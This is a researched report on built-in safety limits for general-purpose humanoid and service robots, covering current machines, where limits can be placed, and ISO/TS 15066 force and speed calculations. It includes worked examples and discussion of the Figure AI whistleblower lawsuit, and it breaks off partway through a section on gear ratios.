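# Built-in capability limits for general-purpose humanoid and service robots

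## What general-purpose robots are designed to do, and what counts as a built-in limit

A general-purpose robot is one that a company sells to do many tasks, including tasks the company did not list in advance. Few robots at work today fit that description. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, and most robots in service still repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars. Makers intend the newer machines for warehouses, care homes and kitchens, where people stand within arm's reach and the work changes from hour to hour. A robot needs a fairly strong body to be useful there, and a strong body can hurt someone. One response is to build in limits. A built-in limit is a restriction on what a robot can or will do that its maker sets and its ordinary user cannot remove, such as a cap on hand speed or a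 refusal to handle boiling water.

### Humanoid, service and assistive robots

A humanoid robot has a human-like shape, with a head, arms and usually two legs. A service robot does useful work for people outside industrial production. An assistive robot is a service robot that helps a person who is old, ill or disabled with daily life. These labels overlap, and a robot's label can change with its job even if its hardware stays the same. For example, a humanoid is an industrial robot when it feeds parts to a press in a car plant, and a service robot when it carries towels in a hotel.

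The argument for the human shape is that people built the world around their own bodies, so a machine with arms and legs can use existing stairs, shelves and door handles. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) accepts this argument but adds that other kinds of robot do many of the same jobs better, including moving materials and repetitive assembly. Copying the full range of human movement adds cost and complexity, and average selling prices for humanoids were as high as $200,000 in 2024. Many of the robots built in the next few years will probably look less human, as Rachman and colleagues also expect. A sensible rule about limits would therefore cover a wheeled cart with one arm as well as a walking humanoid.

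Existing assistive robots listed in the Stanford review include companions that help with daily tasks, exoskeletons that help people move, and small devices that call for help after a fall. The review projects that a fifth of Americans will be over 65 by 2030, with too few caregivers, and suggests humanoids could help with lifting, mobility and bringing medication. Limits for these tasks are hard to set. For example, helping a person out of a chair takes real force, applied to someone whose bones may break easily. A robot that is too weak to apply that force, or is programmed never to touch anyone, cannot help the person up.

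### From an instruction to a motor

Suppose someone asks a home robot to bring a bottle of water from the refrigerator. Microphones pick up the request and a language model interprets it. In NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, a built-in large language model handles conversation, while a separate model, Redwood AI, handles chores.

Redwood AI is a robot foundation model, a large neural network that has learned from many tasks and turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Such a model usually outputs a short run of targets, covering perhaps a second of motion, that specify where each hand should go and how far the fingers should close. The model then takes in new images and issues new targets, repeating this until the bottle is in the person's hand.

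A motion controller takes those targets and calculates how far each joint must turn and how hard each motor must push, typically hundreds of times a second. On a legged robot it must also maintain balance, because extending an arm shifts the centre of mass and the legs have to compensate. Agility Robotics, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, uses a learned model for this job too, and NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes the simulation software behind it. At the lowest level, electronics supply current to the motors, and sensors in the joints send back measurements of what the joints actually did.

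The commands at the top can come from a foundation model, a script or a person. An engineer can script a fixed sequence of movements, which works well on a factory floor where nothing moves unexpectedly. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot from a distance through a headset or a phone. The motors run the same way in every case, so a limit that acts on them applies wherever the commands come from. A limit that engineers train into the model has no effect once a person takes over.

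The foundation model is the least predictable part of the chain, largely because training data is scarce. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Robot models learn from episodes, each a full record of what one robot saw and did during one task. The largest robot datasets in the Stanford review hold about a million episodes. Simulation supplies more at low cost, but simulated kitchens tend to leave out the odd things that happen in real ones.

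Even a good model's errors add up. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, would make 100 mistakes a day. Most would be minor, such as dropping a sock. Built-in limits are meant to keep the rest from injuring anyone.

### Machines on the market in late 2026

The table below compares four machines from three makers. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives unusually full specifications, and the company's ordering announcement gives the prices. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, gives Agility's official figures for its newest robot, Digit 5. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes the robot's intended work. Figure, Boston Dynamics and Unitree make rival humanoids.

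| Robot and maker | Intended tasks | Mass, size and speed | Payload | State of sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (1X) | Household chores, fetching things, answering the door | 30 kg, 1.68 m tall; walks at 1.4 m/s, runs at up to 6.2 m/s; hands reach 8.0 m/s | 8 kg arm payload, 25 kg carry, 70 kg lift | Pre-order at $20,000, or $499 a month; first home deliveries planned by the end of 2026 |
| Digit 4 (Agility) | Moving and stacking plastic bins | Works up to 1.68 m high | About 16 kg | At work on customers' sites |
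| Digit 5 (Agility) | Loading machines; sorting, sequencing and inspecting parts | 129 kg, 1.81 m tall; works up to 2.2 m high | 22.7 kg | About ten built; early access in the first half of 2027 |
| Optimus (Tesla) | Industrial work first | — | — | Early production; customer shipments planned for 2027 |

The heise article *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the delivery date for NEO and reports that 1X's factory in Hayward, California, is in full production. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports what Elon Musk told investors in October about the status of Optimus. Any physical figures for Optimus would be provisional, because the robots Tesla is building now are not the version it plans to sell.

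NEO has three payload figures because the weight a robot can handle depends on its posture. Holding a load at arm's length puts more torque on the shoulder motor, which is presumably why the arm figure is 8 kg. The robot can carry a heavier load close to its body while walking, and a still heavier one in a single lift. A buyer who hopes the robot will help a parent up from the floor may find the 70 kg figure promising, but the 8 kg figure is much less so.

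Digit 5 weighs more than four times as much as NEO and carries slightly less. Agility expects Digit 5 to lift loads for more than 20 hours a day, and its weight matters mostly when it falls, as legged robots do. 1X made NEO light, with a soft covering and low-inertia drives, and gives its hands a top speed of 8.0 m/s (about 29 km/h). The hardware can reach that speed, but any limit on how fast the hand moves near a person would come from a separate decision by 1X.

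### What the robots do without help

In January 2026, 1X announced a new model that would let NEO "turn any request into an AI capability on demand", even with objects it had never encountered (1X, 2026). The company's product page is more modest, promising early owners "basic autonomy" and, for complex tasks the robot does not know, a session in which a 1X employee supervises it remotely. According to the trade outlet The Robot Report, from the first day NEO should be able to open the door to guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night.

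Outside testers have seen less than that. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, describes a Wall Street Journal test in which NEO did none of its tasks autonomously. Notebookcheck reports that NEO, with a person at the controls, needed 67 seconds to take a bottle of water from a refrigerator and hand it to someone a few steps away. Most of the difficulty was with the refrigerator door. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, had not yet seen any humanoid do a household chore from start to finish. Crowe says laundry includes emptying pockets, treating stains and sorting, which the demonstrations skip.

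This evidence is getting old, and Notebookcheck describes a predecessor of the robot 1X is now making. The production model may well do better. But Vargas (2026) wrote in July, in *Home robots can already walk*, that NEO's hardware still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Outsiders will have little chance to check how well the production model works until it reaches ordinary homes.

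Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* names capability, cost and safety as the barriers to the home market, and warns that a humanoid moving through a crowd is probably being controlled by someone out of sight. Agility sells to warehouses, so it has a commercial reason to tell customers that homes must wait. The Stanford review also places eldercare and home service among the settings that demand the most dexterity and safety, well beyond what current humanoids can manage. But it bases that judgement on a chart adapted from Agility's own blog, so the two sources are not fully independent. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind quoted by Rachman and colleagues, estimates that robots are 5 to 10 years away from being part of daily life.

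Digit has the best record of real work, but that work is narrow. At the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and sets them on conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports GXO's count of more than 100,000 totes. GXO and Agility signed their commercial agreement in June 2024, so the total averages at least about 120 totes a day for the whole site, which is not a demanding pace. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation across all its customers, equivalent to one robot running nonstop for about seven and a half years.

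Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), a review for investors based on filings and press interviews, lists what is missing from these totals. Agility's slides list three robots at GXO and an accuracy of about 98% "while on-task". If that figure is per tote, about one tote in fifty goes wrong. Nobody publishes how many totes a robot moves in an hour or how often a person has to step in. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that GXO has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. Agility took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

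Tesla has produced many more robots and put fewer to work for customers. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report in The Information that output reached several hundred a week in August. Tesla uses most of those robots internally for testing, training and data collection. Optimus has a general-purpose body, but for now the robots in Tesla's factories do single-purpose jobs that engineers programmed in advance, and they work in supervised areas.

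Industry estimates suggest that worldwide shipments are also a poor measure of useful work. Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October that buyers had installed about 20,000 in 2025 but that the number working was in the low thousands. Most of the rest went to entertainment. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, divides Chinese demand into about 50% factories, 30% government and private programmes, and 20% exhibitions and demonstrations. Zhou's and Fang's figures are estimates by people close to the industry, and Nexithon Technologies repeats them without a way to check them.

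Some factory results are stronger. In one eight-hour trial in China, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the time to make a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. These machines are good at repeating a task under fixed conditions, but homes offer few chances to do that.

### What makes a limit built in

A robot has a built-in limit when its maker has arranged things so that it will not do something, whatever its owner says or sets. A home robot that will not lift a pot of boiling water under any instructions or settings has such a limit. A robot might also never lift the pot for other reasons, which are not built-in limits. Its fingers may slip on the handle, which is a shortfall the maker would like to fix. The maker may tell the owner in the manual never to ask, but that is an instruction to the owner and does not restrain the robot. Or the owner may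 have marked the kitchen as out of bounds in an app, a setting the owner can change later.

A visitor watching the robot could not tell these cases apart, but the difference can show over time. 1X promises that NEO will gain abilities with every software update, so a shortfall that kept the robot away from the stove in January could be gone by June without anyone having decided that it should go near stoves. Much of the present safety of home humanoids depends on shortfalls of this kind, since the robots are few and slow at most tasks, and a person is often controlling them. These conditions will end if the companies succeed.

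Physical barriers can also be mistaken for built-in limits. Earlier versions of Digit had to work behind barriers, which protected people well enough but belonged to the building and did not move with the robot. Barriers are also expensive, and Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a warehouse cannot put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. Agility designed Digit 5 to work without them by detecting people nearby and stopping or sitting down to avoid a collision. Any humanoid will need this kind of built-in protection before it can share a house with a family, because barriers are not practical in a home.

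Some features are harder to classify. The Robot Report mentions "no go" zones, parts of the home that NEO will never enter. If the owner draws the zone and can redraw it, the zone is a preference, although the owner may be unable to switch off the software that enforces it. A motor too weak to break a person's arm is a built-in limit, even if the maker chose it because it was cheap, since the maker set the limit and the user cannot remove it.

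The definition specifies an "ordinary user" because a maker can nearly always change its own limits, and a trained technician often can. In a warehouse, staff set up Digit's workflows through Agility's management software, and the worker beside the robot has no such access. The buyer and the user are often the same person at home, but frequently different people in care, where a daughter or a care-home manager may set up the robot for a resident. A limit the manager chose is not built in by this definition, but the resident has no more power to change it than a built-in one.

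The Stanford review says humanoids should not erode people's sense of agency, and gives the ability to override a robot's actions as an example of that agency. A built-in limit is one the user cannot override. If a robot will not lift a pot from the stove, this is a nuisance at worst for a healthy adult, but someone who cannot lift the pot loses the use of the stove. Limits on assistive robots therefore need a better justification than limits on a robot that stacks bins, even though the risk of injury is also higher with assistive robots.

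### What a maker can limit, and where

A maker can limit a robot's physical output (its force, speed and payload), its task scope (the tasks, objects and places it may deal with), and its autonomy (how much it decides and does without a person's approval or control).

These limits protect against different accidents. A robot with hands too weak to bruise anyone can still bring the wrong pills. A robot that may handle only plastic totes can still fall on the person next to it. Requiring a person's approval for each action might catch the wrong pills if the person is paying attention, but would do little about a fall that takes less than a second. Agility's list of unsolved problems for the home relates to all of these limits. The company asks how a robot should tell a person from an object, when and where it may touch someone and with how much force, and how to allow for errors of judgement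 when it decides to move something heavy or hot.

How well a limit holds depends largely on where it is built in. The lowest level is the robot's body. NEO's soft covering, enclosed joints and lightweight drives limit it at all times, whoever is in command, and no software update can remove them. But these physical limits don't adjust to the situation, so a motor too weak to hurt a child is also too weak to lift an adult, even one who has asked for help.

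The layer above the body is a safety-rated controller. "Safety-rated" means that engineers have built and tested a protective function, such as a speed monitor, to meet a stated probability of dangerous failure. The function is simple and separate from the AI, so an error in the foundation model does not disable it. Agility Robotics says in *Built for the Real World* that its third-generation Digit had only one such function, a remote emergency stop, which it later added to. This kind of controller can work with distances, speeds and forces, but it cannot tell a cup of tea from a cup of bleach.

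That distinction depends on the AI model, because no other part of the robot can interpret a scene or a request. Most limits on task scope must therefore be built at least partly into the model, which makes them less reliable. A network that has learned to refuse certain requests does not always refuse them. Its error rate depends on how someone phrases the request and what the camera sees, and engineers cannot yet estimate its probability of failure as they can for a speed monitor.

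The last place for a limit is outside the robot, in the maker's remote service. The company can use this service to withhold an ability until the customer's robot has passed some check, route a difficult job to a human operator, or block a task across a whole fleet within hours of an accident. Such a limit is the easiest to correct after a mistake and, for the same reason, the easiest for the company to relax. It also depends on a working connection and on the company staying in business, so the maker has to decide in advance what the robot may do if the connection drops during a task, for example while it is holding someone's arm.

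## Calculating how hard and how fast a robot may touch a person

NEO's hands can reach 8.0 m/s, and 1X has to decide how much of that speed the robot may use beside a person. Engineers usually work backwards from the force at which contact begins to hurt. They calculate how much energy the body can absorb before the force gets that high, and from this find the fastest the arm may be moving when it hits someone. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, but its inputs are harder to defend because they come from healthy adults and describe blunt contact.

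### Where the force limits come from

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the most widely used limits in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It describes four ways of sharing the space, and only one of them, power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to touch a person. For this method, the specification sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body.

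Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these numbers mainly to a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a measuring instrument against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded the load at which each person began to feel pain. Earlier recommendations from German accident insurers supplied other reference values, including forces that carry a low risk of minor injury.

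The Mainz researchers tested only slow, sustained pressure, which engineers call quasi-static contact, such as when a robot pins someone's hand against a table. A transient contact is a brief blow from which the body can recoil, and ISO/TS 15066 puts the dividing line at half a second. People can tolerate more force if it is brief, so the transient limits are at least twice the quasi-static ones. The chest limit, for example, is 140 N for a squeeze, about the weight of a 14 kg object, and 280 N for a blow.

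ISO/TS 15066 has no limits for transient contact with the skull, forehead or face, because designers are supposed to prevent contact there wherever they reasonably can. That is feasible in a factory, where a standing adult's head is often above the robot's work. At home, the head of a small child or someone in a wheelchair may be level with a humanoid's hands.

In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, and merged the separate specification into it, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The contact limits moved unchanged into an annex. Under the new text, only an application can qualify as collaborative, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular place. Zanella and colleagues warn that the older habit of calling the robot itself collaborative may lead buyers to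 conclude that it is safe in any use.

This change is awkward for general-purpose robots, because their makers cannot know every job in advance. ISO 10218 applies only to industrial use, and ISO 13482 covers robots for personal care and the home. But a company that wants a force limit for a home robot will probably start from the industrial values, since they cover most of the body and engineers know them well.

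### From a force to a speed

A robot can control its speed before a collision, but it cannot directly set the force, which depends partly on the person it hits. To relate speed to force, engineers simplify the collision to two masses and a spring. The robot's arm is a mass *m*_robot moving at speed *v*, and the body part it hits is a mass *m*_human at rest. The flesh between them is a spring of stiffness *k*, the force needed per unit of compression.

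The arm arrives with a kinetic energy of ½*m*_robot*v*². As the spring compresses, it slows the arm and pushes the body part away, until both are moving at the same speed. The total momentum stays the same throughout, so this shared speed is

*v*_shared = *m*_robot*v* / (*m*_robot + *m*_human)

At this moment the spring is at its tightest and the force on the person is at its peak. Some of the original energy is still in the motion of the two masses, and the rest has gone into compressing the flesh. Subtracting one from the other gives the energy in the flesh:

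½*m*_robot*v*² − ½(*m*_robot + *m*_human)*v*_shared² = ½*μv*²

Here *μ* is the reduced mass, given by 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_human + 1/*m*_robot. It is always smaller than either mass, and when one is much smaller than the other, *μ* is close to the smaller one.

A spring pushing back with force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*. The two expressions describe the same energy, so

*F*²/2*k* = ½*μv*²

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

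Setting *F* to the maximum permitted force gives the highest speed at which the arm may touch the person. If the person is moving too, *v* is the speed at which the two approach each other, so the arm must move more slowly when someone hurries towards it.

ISO's derivation assumes that the robot and the person do not bounce apart. In *Humanoid robots*, a set of lecture slides from the Czech Technical University in Prague, Hoffmann (2024) calls this a worst-case assumption because all the lost energy then goes into the body part the robot hits. But Zanella and colleagues get the same formula without this assumption. The force peaks before any bounce can happen, so bouncing does not change the peak, and a maker should not count the assumption as a safety margin.

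### A worked example: a blow to the chest

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, and a mass of 40 kg. Suppose the robot's arm has an effective mass of 3 kg, which is the mass a person would feel if the arm struck them. The reduced mass is then 2.79 kg, and with the transient limit of 280 N the formula gives

*v* = 280 / √(2.79 × 25,000) ≈ 1.06 m/s

This is the speed of a leisurely walk. The chest absorbs about 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of an apple that has fallen one metre.

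At 8.0 m/s, the top speed of NEO's hands, the same arm would strike with about 2,100 N, or seven and a half times the limit. That figure is rough, because the chest would have to compress by more than 8 cm to produce it, and a real chest's stiffness changes over that distance. NEO's arm may also have a lower effective mass than 3 kg. But even at 1 kg the speed limit would be only about 1.8 m/s, so 1X would have to keep the hands far below their top speed near people to stay within these values.

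The model also shows how little time there is to react. In this example, the force peaks about 17 milliseconds after first contact, whatever the speed, so a robot that brakes only after detecting contact has very little time to reduce the peak force. The arm therefore has to be slow enough before it touches anyone, and speed monitors are the usual way to ensure this.

### How payload, posture and padding change the answer

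If the same arm picks up an 8 kg load, its effective mass rises to 11 kg and its maximum speed falls to 0.60 m/s. The maker therefore has to choose the payload limit and the speed limit together. If the arm is to move at 0.8 m/s near people, it can carry about 2.6 kg, and at the full 1.06 m/s it cannot carry anything. The maker could instead vary the speed with the load, but then the robot needs a way to determine the mass of its load. Otherwise it must always stay within the speed allowed for its heaviest permitted load.

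How much a load lowers a robot's permitted speed depends on which part of the body the robot hits. ISO/TS 15066 treats the forearm as a mass of 2 kg, which is light enough to move out of the way whether the robot weighs 3 kg or 11 kg, so adding the 8 kg load lowers the permitted speed by only about 16%. For the thigh, ISO uses a person's full body weight, 75 kg, because a standing person cannot pull a leg back from a blow. The same load then lowers the permitted speed by about 45%.

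The robot's own effective mass is harder to pin down. ISO/TS 15066 has a simple rule, which is to take half the mass of the moving parts and add the payload. An arm with 6 kg of moving parts and empty hands comes out at 3 kg. In reality, effective mass changes with posture and with the direction of the blow. A bent arm gives way easily if something pushes it sideways, while a straight arm moving along its own length has more of the robot's mass behind it. The more exact formula is

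*m*_effective = 1 / (*u*ᵀ *J M*⁻¹ *J*ᵀ *u*)

where *u* is the direction of the blow, *M* is a matrix describing the inertia of the joints, and *J* is a matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the point of contact.

Zanella and colleagues point out that the simple rule often overestimates the effective mass, which makes the robot needlessly slow. In some postures it underestimates the effective mass, so the robot may hit harder than the limit allows. Hoffmann shows measurements from two industrial arms in which the forces differed by 100%, although the speed, masses and stiffness were the same and the ISO model predicts equal forces. A humanoid has more joints than an industrial arm and can reach the same object in many postures, so its maker can have it choose one with a low effective mass. But having so many postures also makes it hard to test every one in which the robot might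 hit someone.

A walking robot hits a person with the mass of its whole body. If a 30 kg robot such as NEO walked stiffly into someone's chest, the formula would limit its speed to 0.43 m/s, less than a third of its normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s. For the 129 kg Digit 5, the limit is 0.32 m/s. The fourfold increase in weight makes fairly little difference because the person's 40 kg is now the smaller mass. But a heavy robot pushes the person along at close to its own speed. A healthy adult would step back, but someone who needs a walking frame might fall and be hurt by the floor. The formula doesn't account for this risk because it describes only the force at the point of contact.

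Padding adds a second spring in series with the flesh, which lowers the combined stiffness. A pad as soft as the chest halves *k* and raises the permitted speed from 1.06 to about 1.50 m/s. The pad must be thick enough to compress by about 11 mm before the force reaches 280 N. A thinner pad would flatten completely and then behave like the hard surface beneath it.

Second, padding spreads the force over a larger area. This helps where the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit, as with a narrow edge or a fingertip. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed in such cases. Covers and rounded edges spread the force fairly cheaply, but they don't help when an object sticks out of the robot's hand.

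All of this assumes the person can recoil. Someone lying in bed, or standing between the robot and a kitchen counter, may have no room to move. ISO/TS 15066 covers such cases only through its lower quasi-static force limits. Zanella and colleagues argue that the calculation should also treat the trapped person as immovable, by replacing *μ* with the robot's full effective mass. The table shows how much these conditions matter for the chest.

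| Contact with the chest | Effective mass of robot | Force limit | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty arm, person can recoil | 3 kg | 280 N | 1.06 m/s |
| Empty arm with a pad as soft as the chest | 3 kg | 280 N | 1.50 m/s |
| Arm holding 8 kg | 11 kg | 280 N | 0.60 m/s |
| Whole 30 kg robot walking | 30 kg | 280 N | 0.43 m/s |
| Empty arm, person trapped | 3 kg | 140 N | 0.51 m/s |
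| Arm holding 8 kg, person trapped | 11 kg | 140 N | 0.27 m/s |

Assistive robots will often work with people who cannot move away, so the last two rows are probably the relevant ones. Even those speeds account only for the initial impact. The motors may keep pushing afterward, and even a slow-moving arm can squeeze a person as hard as its motors allow. A maker therefore needs to limit force as well as speed. Low-inertia joints reduce the effective mass and so soften the impact, but they do not by themselves prevent squeezing.

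### The Head Injury Criterion

A maker can also describe a robot's safety with the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a score that car-safety engineers use in crash tests. In a robot test, the robot strikes a dummy's head and a sensor inside records the acceleration in multiples of gravity (*g*). For any stretch of the recording,

HIC = duration in seconds × (average acceleration in *g*)^2.5

The final score is the highest value from any stretch, and stretches are often limited to 15 milliseconds. Because of the power of 2.5, a short, violent jolt scores much higher than a long, gentle push that adds the same speed. American crash rules use the 15-millisecond limit and allow a score of up to 700 for a dummy the size of an average man.

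Suppose a maker advertises a score below 250, which corresponds to an average acceleration of less than about 49 *g* over the full 15 milliseconds. The blow in the test then jolted the head much less than regulators tolerate in a car crash. This is good evidence that the same blow would be unlikely to cause a severe brain injury in an average adult.

A low score on the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) is weak evidence of anything beyond a low risk of serious head injury. ISO/TS 15066 treats the head as a mass of 4.4 kg with a stiffness of 150 N/mm. With those values in the two-mass model, an impact from a 3 kg arm moving at 1 m/s gives an HIC of only about 2. To reach 250, the arm would have to hit the head at about 6.6 m/s, with a peak force of about 3,400 N. A robot could therefore stay under 250 and still hit someone's head with more than twenty times the forehead's pain limit of 130 N.

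A robot could also crush a head against a wall and score close to zero on HIC, because the head would barely accelerate. HIC does not register a finger in the eye or a blow to the throat either. A single score means little unless the maker also gives the test speed, the part of the robot that made contact, and what the robot was carrying. A buyer would learn more from a table of measured forces at the robot's normal working speeds.

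### People and objects the limits do not cover

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and ISO/TS 15066 has no values for children or frail people. A maker cannot get these values by changing only the body mass in the formula. Replacing the 40 kg used for the chest with 10 kg, for a small child, raises the permitted speed from 1.06 to 1.17 m/s, because a lighter body recoils more easily. This does not mean that robots may move faster around toddlers, because the two numbers that matter most for a child, the tolerable force and the stiffness of the body, are missing.

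Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that acceptable limits depend on the user and the situation. For example, they say a robot working near a premature baby's head or airway would need evidence specific to that kind of patient. They also want makers to state whom a robot is for and what kinds of contact it may make. If a maker sells a robot for elder care based on data from healthy adults, this requirement would at least make the mismatch visible.

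Using pain as the threshold is defensible because pain normally begins well before injury, so a robot that causes no pain should cause no injury either. Researchers also have no good alternative, because most injury data come from dead bodies, crash dummies and reconstructions of accidents. Those sources can show when a skull breaks but not when a living person bruises. The pain limits are probably cautious for a healthy warehouse worker.

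The defence is weaker for the people who use assistive robots. Someone with nerve damage may feel nothing while the skin is being injured. Fragile bones or very thin skin narrow the gap between the force that hurts and the force that injures, and a person with advanced dementia may be unable to tell anyone that something hurts. Lowering the force limit for such users would be a simple precaution, and it would lower the permitted speed in proportion. But ISO/TS 15066 gives no factor for this reduction, so a maker would have to guess one.

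ISO/TS 15066 states that its values rest on limited data and may change. Zanella and colleagues cite newer experiments that measure real impacts instead of slow pressure, and that distinguish the onset of pain from the most pain a person can bear. Results from such experiments should eventually replace the rule that doubles the limit for brief impacts.

Objects in the robot's hand are a more serious problem, because the contact limits are set for blunt surfaces. Zanella and colleagues associate sharp pain from a needle with pressures above 1,000 N/cm². A knife tip with an area of one square millimetre reaches that pressure at just 10 N. In the chest example, the 3 kg arm would produce 10 N at about 4 cm per second, which is too slow for almost any useful work. A pan of hot oil can cause severe burns at any speed. Pagliarani and colleagues say that sharp, hot, electrical and chemical hazards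 each need their own criteria. Since no speed limit makes a knife safe, a home robot probably needs restrictions on which objects it may carry near people.

The limits can also be too strict for deliberate contact, such as helping a person out of a chair. A 70 kg adult weighs about 690 N, nearly five times the quasi-static limit for the chest. A robot could support that weight only by spreading it over several parts of the body, as a human carer or a sling does. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that over-cautious limits on speed and separation can prevent robots from giving useful physical help.

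Low force limits reduce an assistive robot's usefulness much more than low speed limits do. At 0.27 m/s, a hand takes just over two seconds to move 60 cm, which most people could tolerate. But a robot limited to pushing with 140 N may be unable to help someone stand up. It would make sense for makers to set strict speed limits and work out separate force limits for deliberate contact with people who need physical help.

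### The impact tests alleged at Figure AI

Allegations about how hard one humanoid can hit became public through an employment lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

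The complaint describes impact tests that Gruendel ran on the Figure 02, the company's second model. It alleges, as quoted in Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced impacts "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, cutting a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee. It further alleges that Figure's chief engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked.

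A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

The alleged forces are at least physically plausible. ISO/TS 15066 sets a different pain threshold for each part of the body, so the alleged force depends on which threshold Gruendel used. If it was the 130 N limit for the forehead, the force would be twenty times that, or 2,600 N. In the two-mass model, a 3 kg arm moving at about 5 m/s would produce this force on a head, and that speed is below the top hand speed that 1X gives for NEO. The same blow would score only about 130 on the Head Injury Criterion. Gruendel's allegation could therefore be accurate even if Figure truthfully advertised a score below 250.

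A robot that moved fast in a test might not move that fast near people. A speed limit in normal use could keep the forces far lower, though much would depend on how reliable that limit was. Figure has also introduced a newer model, the Figure 03, and scrapped most of its Figure 02 robots, so the measurements, even if correct, do not describe the robot it now makes.

As of reports from late 2025, Figure had denied Gruendel's accusation and no court had tested the measurements. The law firm DDG explains in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that Gruendel relies on California laws against retaliation, one of which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Gruendel could therefore win by showing that the concerns were reasonable and that Figure fired him for raising them, without the court deciding how hard the robot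 hits.

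## Limits built into motors, joints and body size

1X may conclude from the calculation for the chest that a hand should move at about 1 m/s beside a person, but a motor that can drive the hand at 8 m/s will do so if it receives the wrong command. Lens (2012) compares robot arms in the worst case of this kind, a software or hardware fault that leaves the full supply voltage on the motors. The damage then depends on the arm's motors, gears, mass and covering, and only the limits built into those parts still hold.

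### Torque, current and voltage

An electric motor's torque, or turning force, rises roughly in proportion to the current through it, and its top speed rises with the voltage, so undersized electronics can limit both. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an unintended example, a two-armed robot that the RAI Institute in Massachusetts built to throw, catch and bat baseballs. Its off-the-shelf motor drivers supply at most 70 A, although the motors can take peaks of 130 A, so the arms never reach their full torque. This is a drawback in a baseball robot, but the maker of a home robot could fit an undersized driver on purpose. The driver would have to be physically unable to pass more current, because a 70 A limit set in its firmware is software and could be changed.

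A robot's motor may also exert more torque on a person than its specification sheet lists. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid arm from the Korean university KAIST whose shoulder motor can deliver 56 Nm for half an hour or 180 Nm for 26 seconds. Heat limits how long the motor can sustain each torque. If the arm pinned someone against a wall for ten seconds, it could apply the full 180 Nm the whole time.

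A given torque produces more force closer to the joint. To hold 8 kg at a distance of 60 cm from the shoulder, a robot needs about 47 Nm at that joint, ignoring the arm's own weight. With the same torque and an empty hand, the robot can push with 78 N at the hand and 314 N at a point on the upper arm 15 cm from the shoulder. The second force is more than twice the 140 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a squeeze of the chest.

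A slip clutch limits the torque a motor can apply to a limb. A spring presses plates together between the motor and the limb, and the plates slide once the torque exceeds a set value, even if the motor is at full power. The maker has to set that value high enough for the limb to carry its payload, which still leaves enough torque to crush someone near the joint.

### Why a 10:1 gear feels so different from a 100:1 gear

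Robot motors spin fast with little torque, so designers put gears between the motor and the joint. With a gear ratio of 10:1, the motor turns ten times for each turn of the joint, which gives ten times the torque at a tenth of the speed. The gears also work in reverse. When a person pushes the arm, the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) has to speed up ten times as much as the joint does, and the gears then multiply its resistance by ten again. The rotor's inertia as felt at the joint is called its reflected inertia, and it grows with the square of the gear ratio *N*:

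*J*_reflected = *N*² *J*_rotor

At 10:1 the reflected inertia is 100 times the rotor's own, and at 100:1 it is 10,000 times.

The KAIST shoulder motor has a gear ratio of 22:1 and a reflected inertia of 0.0576 kg m², so its rotor alone has an inertia of about 0.00012 kg m². The table shows how much mass the same motor would add at a hand 60 cm from the joint with different gear ratios. This mass is the reflected inertia divided by the square of the distance. The figures leave out friction and the mass of the arm itself.

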